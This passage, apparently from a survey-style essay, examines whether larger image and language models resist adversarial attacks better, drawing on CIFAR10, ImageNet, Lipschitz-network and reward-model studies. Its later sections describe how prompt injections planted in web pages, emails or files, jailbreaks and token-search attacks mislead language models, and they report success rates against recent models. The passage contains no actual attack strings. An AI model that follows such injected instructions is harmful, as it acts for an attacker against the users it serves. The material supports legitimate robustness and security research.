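Because the required size is nd, ten times as many training images call for ten times as many parameters. Developers could therefore make a small network meet the requirement by discarding most of its training images, but this would hardly help it on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues showed that robustness on new images can require far more data than ordinary accuracy does, so a network that meets the size requirement is not necessarily robust on new images.

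The two results fit together because n in the law counts the noisy labels that a model has to fit. Rearranging the law, a model with p parameters and Lipschitz constant L can push its training error below the noise level by at most about

ε = σL × √(p/(nd)).

For coin-flip labels with d = 1,000, L = 1 and ten million parameters, this margin is about 0.32 with 100,000 examples and 0.1 with a million. A smooth model of fixed size therefore memorizes less of the noise as the dataset grows. It needs more parameters only if it must also fit the additional noise.

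Bubeck and Sellke use the same argument to show that, for smooth models, the gap between the average loss on the training data and on new data is at most of order L × √(p/(nd)), plus terms that also shrink as n grows. So if most training images have scores well away from zero, and the dataset is large enough, most new images do too. In a smooth model, such a score guarantees a safe radius, so more data makes robustness on the training images carry over to new ones without any increase in p.

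Zhai and colleagues used unlabelled images to improve robustness. A training method can require a classifier to give the same answer, whatever it is, for an unlabelled image and for slightly altered copies of it. This adds examples of how the classifier should behave under attack but no noisy labels for it to memorize, so the n in the law stays the same.

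## What happened as robust image classifiers grew

Since 2021, researchers have trained robust ImageNet classifiers with one to two billion parameters, fewer than the 10 to 100 billion that Bubeck and Sellke suggested. Robust accuracy has risen a good deal. But the larger networks usually also had more training images, more compute and newer training methods, so only some of the experiments isolate the effect of size.

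### Compute, data and size on CIFAR10

CIFAR10 images are small enough that a research group can train hundreds of networks on them. The standard test of robustness is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that the best score rose from 44%, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 71% in 2023. To estimate how much further compute could raise it, they adversarially trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the strength of the training attacks, the length of training, the loss and the activation function. Some networks also trained on a million pictures from an image generator.

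The best robust accuracy for a given amount of compute grew in proportion to compute^0.01. Ten times as much compute therefore raises accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%, while carbon emissions rise about ninefold. On this trend, going from 60% to 71% would take roughly 20 million times as much compute. But other researchers had already reached 71% using up to 50 million synthetic images, so the trend applies only to one set of training methods.

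Compute increases with longer training and stronger training attacks as well as with model size, so it isn't a measure of size. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained without synthetic images, the results depended heavily on the loss and on whether they averaged the weights during training. With synthetic images, those choices mattered less and size mattered more. They also failed to reproduce a published score of 63.6%, getting 59.9% with what should have been the same settings. That difference is bigger than the gain their trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

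Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated size from data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, and with rare exceptions a network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test images, which combined errors with and without an attack:

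loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E.

The p term shrinks as the network grows, the n term shrinks as the dataset grows, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large both get. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and data. With good images, network size p should grow like compute^0.48 and dataset size n like compute^0.52. With a hundred times the compute, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger. With the poorest images, extra data helps less, so more of the compute should go into network size.

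By this reckoning, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters on more images with the same total compute. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. With more compute and 500 million training samples, their best network reached 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on unaltered images.

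Under the law of robustness, p also grows in proportion to n, because a smooth fit needs about nd parameters. This match is only weak support for the law, since ordinary language models show the same proportion without adversarial training. The ratio of p to n is also far below what the law would require for a smooth fit to all the data. The best network has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of its shallower versions, which is less than one per training sample. Even with an effective dimension of 13, the low end of the range that Pope and colleagues found for CIFAR10, fitting 500 million noisy samples smoothly would take 6.5 billion parameters. The network probably never fits the samples that closely, because it trains on each synthetic image only once or twice.

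The 50,000 original CIFAR10 images made up one training sample in eight, so the network trained on each of them about 1,250 times and may well have memorized them. If all 3,072 pixel values count as dimensions, nd for these images is 154 million. The network has more than twice as many parameters, so on this estimate it is large enough to fit them smoothly, yet it still misclassifies more than a quarter of new images under attack.

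### The predicted ceiling, and the people who took the test

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations. Their best network took a little over 10^21. Training with a billion times as much computation would occupy 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years.

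This extrapolation spans nine orders of magnitude and assumes that the network design and training method stay the same. They conclude that progress needs better algorithms and designs, which would also change the curve.

To find out why there should be a ceiling below 100%, the researchers looked at the attacked images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, labelled the altered versions of these. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44% of the time. If the people had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%.

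Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attack changed what a person sees in roughly 10% of the images, so that the original label no longer fits. A stricter count of invalid images excludes any that two of the four labellers got right or that one labelled correctly with high confidence. That leaves 727 images, or 7%. In 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the altered image seemed to show a different object. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

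So some of the remaining error on this benchmark isn't due to fragility, though it's unclear how much. The human estimate comes from only three members of one team, and they were right only about 89% of the time on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so some images were hard to begin with. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against attacks designed for them. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. But even on the strict count, people can recognize about 1,900 of the images the network gets wrong, so invalid images explain less than a third of its errors.

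### Billion-parameter networks on ImageNet

Tests on ImageNet usually limit the change in each pixel to 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR10, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a network that scored 56% at 4/255. After further training against attacks of 8/255, it scored only 33% at that larger limit.

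They also trained three versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with the same images, nearly the same method and the same number of passes through the data, which makes the comparison of sizes fairly clean. Robust accuracy was 47.5% with 29 million parameters, 52.4% with 50 million and 54.4% with 89 million. Tripling the size added about 7 points, although each pass also took more compute in the larger networks.

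Changes in training added more than that. Singh and colleagues started the smallest of the three networks from one that had already learned to classify unaltered images, varied the training images more heavily, and trained for 300 passes instead of 50. These steps raised its robust accuracy from 37.6% to 49.5%, slightly above that of another group's earlier network, which had 104 million parameters. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels across raised the largest network's accuracy by about a point without changing any parameters.

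In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues increased both model size and the amount of data much further. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run on every training image. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, followed by a short stage with full-size images and stronger attacks. Pictures from the web have captions instead of category labels, so they trained the network to match each of these pictures to its caption, using a text model that they kept fixed.

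The table gives accuracy under a 20-step attack for vision transformers of three sizes, called B, L and H from smallest to largest. Every model's training data included ImageNet's standard 1.28 million images.

| Network | Additional images | Samples in the main stage | Compute, relative to the top row | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | None | 256 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| L | None | 256 million | 3.4 | 54.7% |
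| H | None | 256 million | 11 | 54.9% |
| L | Full ImageNet, 13 million | 256 million | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| L | Full ImageNet, 13 million | 789 million | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| H | Full ImageNet, 13 million | 789 million | 16 | 60.5% |
| L | 400 million from the web | 2.56 billion | 18 | 62.2% |
| H | 1.3 billion from the web | 5.12 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

With only the standard images, going from L to H added 0.2 points for more than three times the compute. With ten times as many different images, the same step added 2.2 points. The more varied images also improved the L network by 1.4 points for the same number of samples. A larger network therefore seems to need more data before it benefits much from its size. The comparisons are not perfectly controlled, since the H network faced slightly stronger attacks in the main stage and smaller images in the longer runs. In the bottom row, size, data and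 training length all change together, so the effect of each can't be separated.

The largest network, ViT-g, has 1,013 million parameters and scored 71.0% under AutoAttack. The previous best had 197 million parameters, was trained only on the standard images, and scored 59.6%. Most of that difference probably doesn't come from size, because an H network with the same web images and training schedule as ViT-g scored 69.8%. The last increase in size therefore added 1.2 points for 1.6 times the compute. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 71.5% using synthetic data and larger models.

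Some of the improvement comes from higher accuracy without an attack, which rose from 78.9% for the previous best network to 83.9% for ViT-g. The attacks also became less effective, changing about 24% of the older network's correct answers and 15% of ViT-g's. ViT-g also did well against changes limited by straight-line distance, the measure in the law of robustness, although Wang and colleagues had not trained it against them. It classified 70.4% of images correctly when the change could have a length of up to 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained only on per-pixel attacks.

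These results suggest that the number of parameters per training image doesn't determine robustness, since the older network had about 150 and ViT-g has 0.8. This is consistent with the law, which applies only to noisy labels that a network fits closely. ViT-g was trained on each web picture about four times, so it may have fitted only the standard ImageNet images closely. For those images, nd is between 51 million and 900 million if the effective dimension is between 40 and 700, and ViT-g has more parameters than that. If the dimension is 7,000, ViT-g is about nine times too small. The result therefore doesn't settle whether ViT-g has enough parameters for a smooth fit.

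### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Adversarial training lowers the success rate of known attacks, but it gives no useful value for L. The problem is particularly bad for the vision transformers, because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews a different approach, which builds a network entirely from layers that can never move two inputs further apart. Its L is therefore at most 1, whatever the training data. The guaranteed radius is s/√2, where s is again the gap between the two highest scores, so running the network once gives both the prediction and its guaranteed radius. Training still has to make s large, because a small s gives a radius too small to be useful.

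Certified accuracy is the share of images that such a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a stated size. No attack within that radius, including one not yet invented, can push accuracy below the certified figure.

These networks used to be small. Most had at most 32 million parameters, according to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, and larger ones soon stopped improving. LipNeXt, their own design, scales to 2 billion parameters. It represents each position in an image by a list of numbers, called channels, and repeats three operations:

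1. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them and so leaves all distances unchanged.
2. It shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, which lets neighbouring parts of the image interact. This only rearranges numbers, so it also preserves distances.
3. It replaces some channels by their absolute values. This can bring two inputs closer together but never move them apart.

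An ordinary training step would make the matrices non-orthogonal. Earlier methods restored orthogonality with heavy computation each time the network ran. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a very small rotation. Approximating the rotation takes only a few matrix multiplications, and the accumulated error is corrected once per pass through the training data.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of size by widening a network while keeping its depth at 32 layers. They used 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 1.

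| Parameters, approximately | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and then stopped rising. One network, with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, appears in two comparisons, with a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other, so a single difference of two points may mean little. The steady rise over five widths is more convincing.

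On all 1,000 categories, certified accuracy kept rising up to 2 billion parameters, though the last doubling added only about one percentage point. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at a radius of 1, and from 40.3% to 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). An earlier network with 51 million parameters had reached 14.2% at a radius of 1.

LipNeXt is the closest of these experiments to the law's setting because it holds L fixed and varies p. For a fixed L, the law limits how closely a network can fit noisy training labels, and this limit loosens as p grows. A direct test would compare training error across network sizes, but Hu and colleagues report only test accuracy, which also depends on how well the network has learned the true categories.

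Another reason for caution is that the guaranteed radius of 1 is small compared with the distances between photographs. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, as in CIFAR10, an image with d pixel values is typically 0.25 × √d from the average image. Rescaling that distance to 1 turns the radius into r = 4/√d. Labelling n random points correctly within a radius r required at least about ndr² parameters, which here comes to 16n. For the roughly 510,000 images in the 400 categories, that is about 8 million, ignoring constants. An effective dimension below d would lower the minimum further.

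Even the smallest network in the table has eight times the law's minimum number of parameters, so that minimum doesn't explain why certified accuracy kept rising as the networks grew to a billion parameters. More likely, LipNeXt's layers are an inefficient way to represent smooth functions, or the larger networks learned better features. The share of correct answers that came with a guarantee hardly changed, from 57% in the smallest network to 58% in the largest, so nearly all the gain in certified accuracy came from classifying more images correctly.

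On CIFAR10 without synthetic images, increasing model size from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 0.14 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at a radius of 0.42. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, doubling the size from 256 to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy at every radius they tested.

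This fits the version of the law that limits the gap between training and test performance to about L × √(p/(nd)). With L fixed, a bigger network has more room to memorize, and more images reduce that room. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, the results are consistent with the law but don't confirm it. They do show that a network can lose robustness on new images as it grows, even when its Lipschitz constant cannot rise.

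Guaranteeing smoothness also greatly reduces accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 classifies only 41.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, less than half the figure for ViT-g. ViT-g was trained on about a thousand times as many images, and its robust accuracy, unlike a certified score, might fall under a stronger attack. But LipNeXt has to be smooth everywhere, including in parts of the input space that contain no photographs, which probably explains some of the difference.

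### Ordinary models

Most image models receive no adversarial training. In the handwritten-digit experiments described earlier, networks trained without it scored 0% under attack at every size. Size seems to help much more when models are larger and disturbances are milder.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the images are altered. The rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 for each tenfold increase in training images. Because larger models tend to have more training data, they also fitted both factors together, which gave drops of 12.5 points for parameters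 and only 0.5 for data.

The success rate of these "attacks" is an average over random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic versions of the same subject. Many of the changes are large and easy to see, but they are not found by searching for a model's weak spots. The law concerns the steepest direction at the steepest point, which random changes almost always miss. A model could therefore do very well on this test and still fail completely against a deliberate attack that uses its gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

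The two numbers also separate the effects of size and data less clearly than they appear to, because the models differ in design, training method and image quality. SwinV2-L, a vision transformer with 198 million parameters, had a success rate of 16.8%, but the fitted line for size gives about 30% for a model that large. This gap is as big as the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. Among models with the same CLIP design, which learns from captioned pictures, those trained on more images were almost always more robust, so the small figure for data probably understates its effect.

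The best evidence that size improves robustness comes from DINOv2, a family of models all trained on the same 142 million carefully selected images. The larger models in the family were more robust, and the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. Models of similar size trained on about 155 times as many images did nearly as well.

Targeted training can make up for a lack of size, at least against a known disturbance. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet50, which has 26 million parameters, for three more passes through ImageNet with a geometric pattern overlaid on half the pictures. The retrained model came closer to human accuracy on a similar pattern than an ordinary vision transformer more than three times its size. It also handled new shapes and rotations, but not new colours.

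## Whether larger language models are harder to mislead

People often mislead language models with ordinary sentences. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into a web page, email or file that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. Other attacks, more like those on image classifiers, use a search program to find a string of tokens that changes the model's answer. The law of robustness gives little reason to expect larger models to resist all of these attacks better, though they might.

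### Why the theorem does not carry over to text

A tiny change to a pixel should not alter a classifier's answer. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the smallest edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token, which can rightly reverse the answer. Adding "not" turns "I would recommend this film" into an unfavourable review. A model that classifies both versions correctly has to respond sharply to one word, so a smoother model isn't necessarily better.

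A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and one could measure the Lipschitz constant L in the space of those lists. But an attacker who can only send text can reach only the points that correspond to tokens, so a sharp change in the model's output between those points may do no harm.

A further problem is that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be of any size, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Self-attention replaces the value at each position in a text with a weighted average of the values at all positions, and the weights depend on products of those values. Suppose three positions have values x, s and −s, and the weights for the first position are proportional to exp(x²), exp(xs) and exp(−xs). When x is zero, the weights are equal and the average is zero. Raising x slightly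 shifts weight from −s to s, so the average rises at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3. This slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model has finitely many possible inputs, which are therefore bounded, and that self-attention has a finite L on bounded inputs. But the bounds that Luo and colleagues review grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs, so they may be too large to guarantee anything. Kim and colleagues designed a version of self-attention, based on distances instead of products, whose L is finite for inputs of any size, but the bound on L still grows with the length of the text, by a factor of about 17 between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens.

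Even a good bound on L would help little against prompt injection, because an injected instruction can be several sentences long and so change the input a lot. Even if the model processes those sentences correctly, it may follow them when it should treat them as part of a document. L does not measure whose instructions a model follows. It is also unclear whether language models fit their training text below the noise level, as the law requires. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether size helps.

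### Size without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the broadest public experiment, reported in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first released in 2024). They used two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained in the same way on about 300 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models they used have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, are more capable, and were trained on 18 trillion tokens.

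They turned these models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training each one for three passes through 20,000 examples. There were six tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful
- judging which of two replies is more harmless
- checking whether two passwords match
- checking whether one word is longer than another

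The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. One chose the tokens at random, and two others searched for tokens that raised the chance of a mistake. As in the tests on image models, the attack success rate counts only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of comparing word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and they showed no obvious gain on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect this is partly because even the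 small Qwen2.5 models were trained on so much data.

These results don't fit a simple version of the law. The smallest classifier had about 380 parameters per example, and the largest about 580,000. If models were easy to mislead because they had too few parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, size should help most on the tasks with the noisiest labels. Those are probably helpfulness and harmlessness, where even the larger models were right only 61% to 71% of the time on unaltered text. But size helped most clearly on film reviews, where the largest models were right at least 95% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the law's explanation, because a task can be hard without having noisy labels, and three passes through the data may not have been enough to fit the noise.

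A seventh task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. Robustness rose steadily with size on this task. But these models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each training example.

### Adversarial training and the attacker's costs

The researchers then trained the classifiers against the strongest attack in repeated rounds. Each round added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

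Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total. Models that started with an advantage kept it but did not increase it.

Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training, but only if the two were similar. After training against attack strings at the end of a text, larger models also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

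Attackers can also use more computation, and in both families their success rate rose smoothly with the amount they used for the search, even after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for training. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much to maintain that rate. Attackers have the advantage in the sense that if both sides keep doubling their computation on a model of fixed size, attacks succeed more and more often.

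On the spam task, larger models took more computation to attack than smaller ones when both had been adversarially trained with the same amount of computation. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

Part of this shift may arise because larger models take more computation to run. Suppose, for illustration, that quadrupling the defender's computation only doubles the computation an attacker needs. Suppose also that a model ten times larger is no more robust after the same number of training rounds, and that each training round and each step of the attacker's search takes ten times as much computation. With the same total training computation, the larger model gets a tenth as many rounds, so the attacker needs about a third as many steps. Since each step takes ten times as much computation,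 the attack takes about three times as much overall. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Pythia models also took more steps to attack before any adversarial training. But it means that a model can take more computation to attack without making fewer mistakes.

The forecast also extrapolates beyond 12 billion parameters from a trend in classifiers with one kind of defence. Howe and colleagues note that generating adversarial examples with less compute could favour the defender, and that developers combine adversarial training with other safeguards, such as separate models that check inputs and outputs.

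### Models that score text

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three publicly available reward models from one series. As far as they know, none had received adversarial training.

In three of the attacks, a search program edited a bad response until it scored higher than a good one. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the model's gradients, or word swaps that were plausible according to another language model. The fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted as a success if the score rose at all. The table gives the attack success rates.

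| Parameters | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

Of the three reward models compared, the one with 3 billion parameters resisted edits best, and the largest was about as easy to fool as the smallest. Inserted sentences worked four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest, though they rarely worked on any of them. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the largest model was built on Llama 3.1 and the others on Llama 3.2. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that a larger reward model can be easier to mislead.

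Adversarial training made a much bigger difference to inserted sentences. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward models. Combining four kinds of adversarial training cut the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%, and that of character and word edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. Plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, although they needed more edits. Training against only one kind of attack often gave little protection from the others. In models that rank search results, for example, training against character and word edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

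A weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. In tests on a search model, adversarial training appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. When the attack was given more steps and more candidates to try at each step, it succeeded 99.7% of the time against the original model and 78% of the time against the adversarially trained one. A weak attack could also make comparisons between models of different sizes misleading.

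In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) looked for a smooth relation between model size and robustness in search. A dense retrieval model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how well their numbers match the query's. They trained models with 0.5 million to 82 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 examples, and tested robustness with an attack that replaced important words in a document with synonyms to raise its rank.

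With ordinary training, robustness tended to improve with size and data, but so erratically that no scaling law fitted. After adversarial training, the results followed smooth curves. For model size p, the loss under attack was about

(694,000/p)^1.14 + 0.22.

This formula gives a loss of 1.67 for the smallest model, 0.28 for one with 8.2 million parameters and 0.22 for the largest. It implies that almost all the benefit of size has come by 82 million parameters. The formula for data levels off at a lower loss, 0.07, and Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on data than on size. The two formulas should roughly agree for the largest model on the largest dataset, but they give losses of 0.22 and 0.09, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The same is true of the researchers' estimate that improving both robustness and ordinary accuracy by 10% would take a model with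 175 billion parameters, about 2,000 times more than the largest they trained.

The scaling laws for image classifiers also showed a smooth curve after adversarial training. One explanation, which Liu and colleagues suggest, is that attacked text is entirely unfamiliar to an ordinary model, so its mistakes are erratic. Once the model has trained on such text, increasing its size and training data helps much as it does on any other task.

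### More computation for each answer

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without changing their parameters. The law's lower bound depends on the number of parameters, p, but not on how long a model computes. If longer reasoning makes a model harder to mislead, a shortage of parameters can't have been the only cause of its mistakes.

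Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to mislead. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem while ignoring a marked part of the prompt, which an attacker used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, the model looked up facts on web pages that contained injected instructions. Neither model had any adversarial training for these tasks. In most cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose first, perhaps because a model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

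Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. Attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning doesn't settle what an ambiguous rule means. Zaremba and colleagues contrast their results with those from larger models, writing that scaling up training without adversarial examples has brought little or no gain in robustness. They cite a 2024 comparison by Ren and others in which models trained with more computation were, if anything, easier to jailbreak.

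*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller models with public weights can also benefit from longer reasoning. But this assumes attackers cannot see the reasoning. When they can, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because a longer text gives a model more chances to write something it should not reveal. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough, since some attacks extract it, and a model that uses tools while it reasons can act before it reaches a final answer.

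Altered images are harder to deal with. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the success rate of image attacks in the OpenAI experiments fell only from 46% to 39% with the longest reasoning. They suggest that reasoning helps only if the model's training enables it to make sense of the attacked input. To test this, they asked models to name the object in each of 200 altered photographs, either immediately or after some reasoning.

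| Model | Adversarial training | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models had to choose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so their scores are not directly comparable. But on the same photographs, unaltered, the two large models scored 63.5% and 57.0% without reasoning. The attack lowered those scores by 36.5 and 44 points, even though its designers had optimized it against other models, so the large models' size did not protect them.

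The table is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the gain for the undefended LLaVA model is only three points (six photographs) smaller than for the lightly trained one. A second experiment is more convincing. McDonald and colleagues used the model's own gradients to alter images, and lengthened the prompt by repeating an instruction that conflicted with the attacker's goal. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for the extensively trained model, but only from 6 to 7 for the undefended one. When the attacks were weaker, the repetitions also helped the lightly trained model.

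### Prompt injection in recent models

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection, and these have fallen quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and is easily misled by others.

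A newer Gray Swan test gives attackers 15 attempts. The attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, released in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes the later Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, resists attacks better than Sonnet 4.6.

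None of these figures comes with a parameter count, so they show progress between generations but not how much of it is due to size. Anthropic has trained its models against such attacks since at least 2024. The model card for that year's Claude 3.5 models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that Anthropic built test sets of prompt injections and "specifically trained on adversarial interactions". Opus 5 also has protection outside the model. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, attributes an attack success rate of about zero to the model's training, probes that detect injections, and a mode of the company's coding tool.

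Models that improve overall from one generation to the next don't always resist attacks better on every test. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark when it was released, but Anthropic described its resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Its scores on coding and computer-use tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Opus 5's improvements in this area were largest in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing.

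An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. In February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. The model had the same parameters throughout, so its size cannot explain these differences.

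Resistance to jailbreaks also varies among the most capable models. FAR.AI, a research organization, tested four of them under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300.

The Decoder reports that no attack through a web browser succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result. Real attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful injections against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has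 an interest in finding them, but one verified success would show that a model is not immune.
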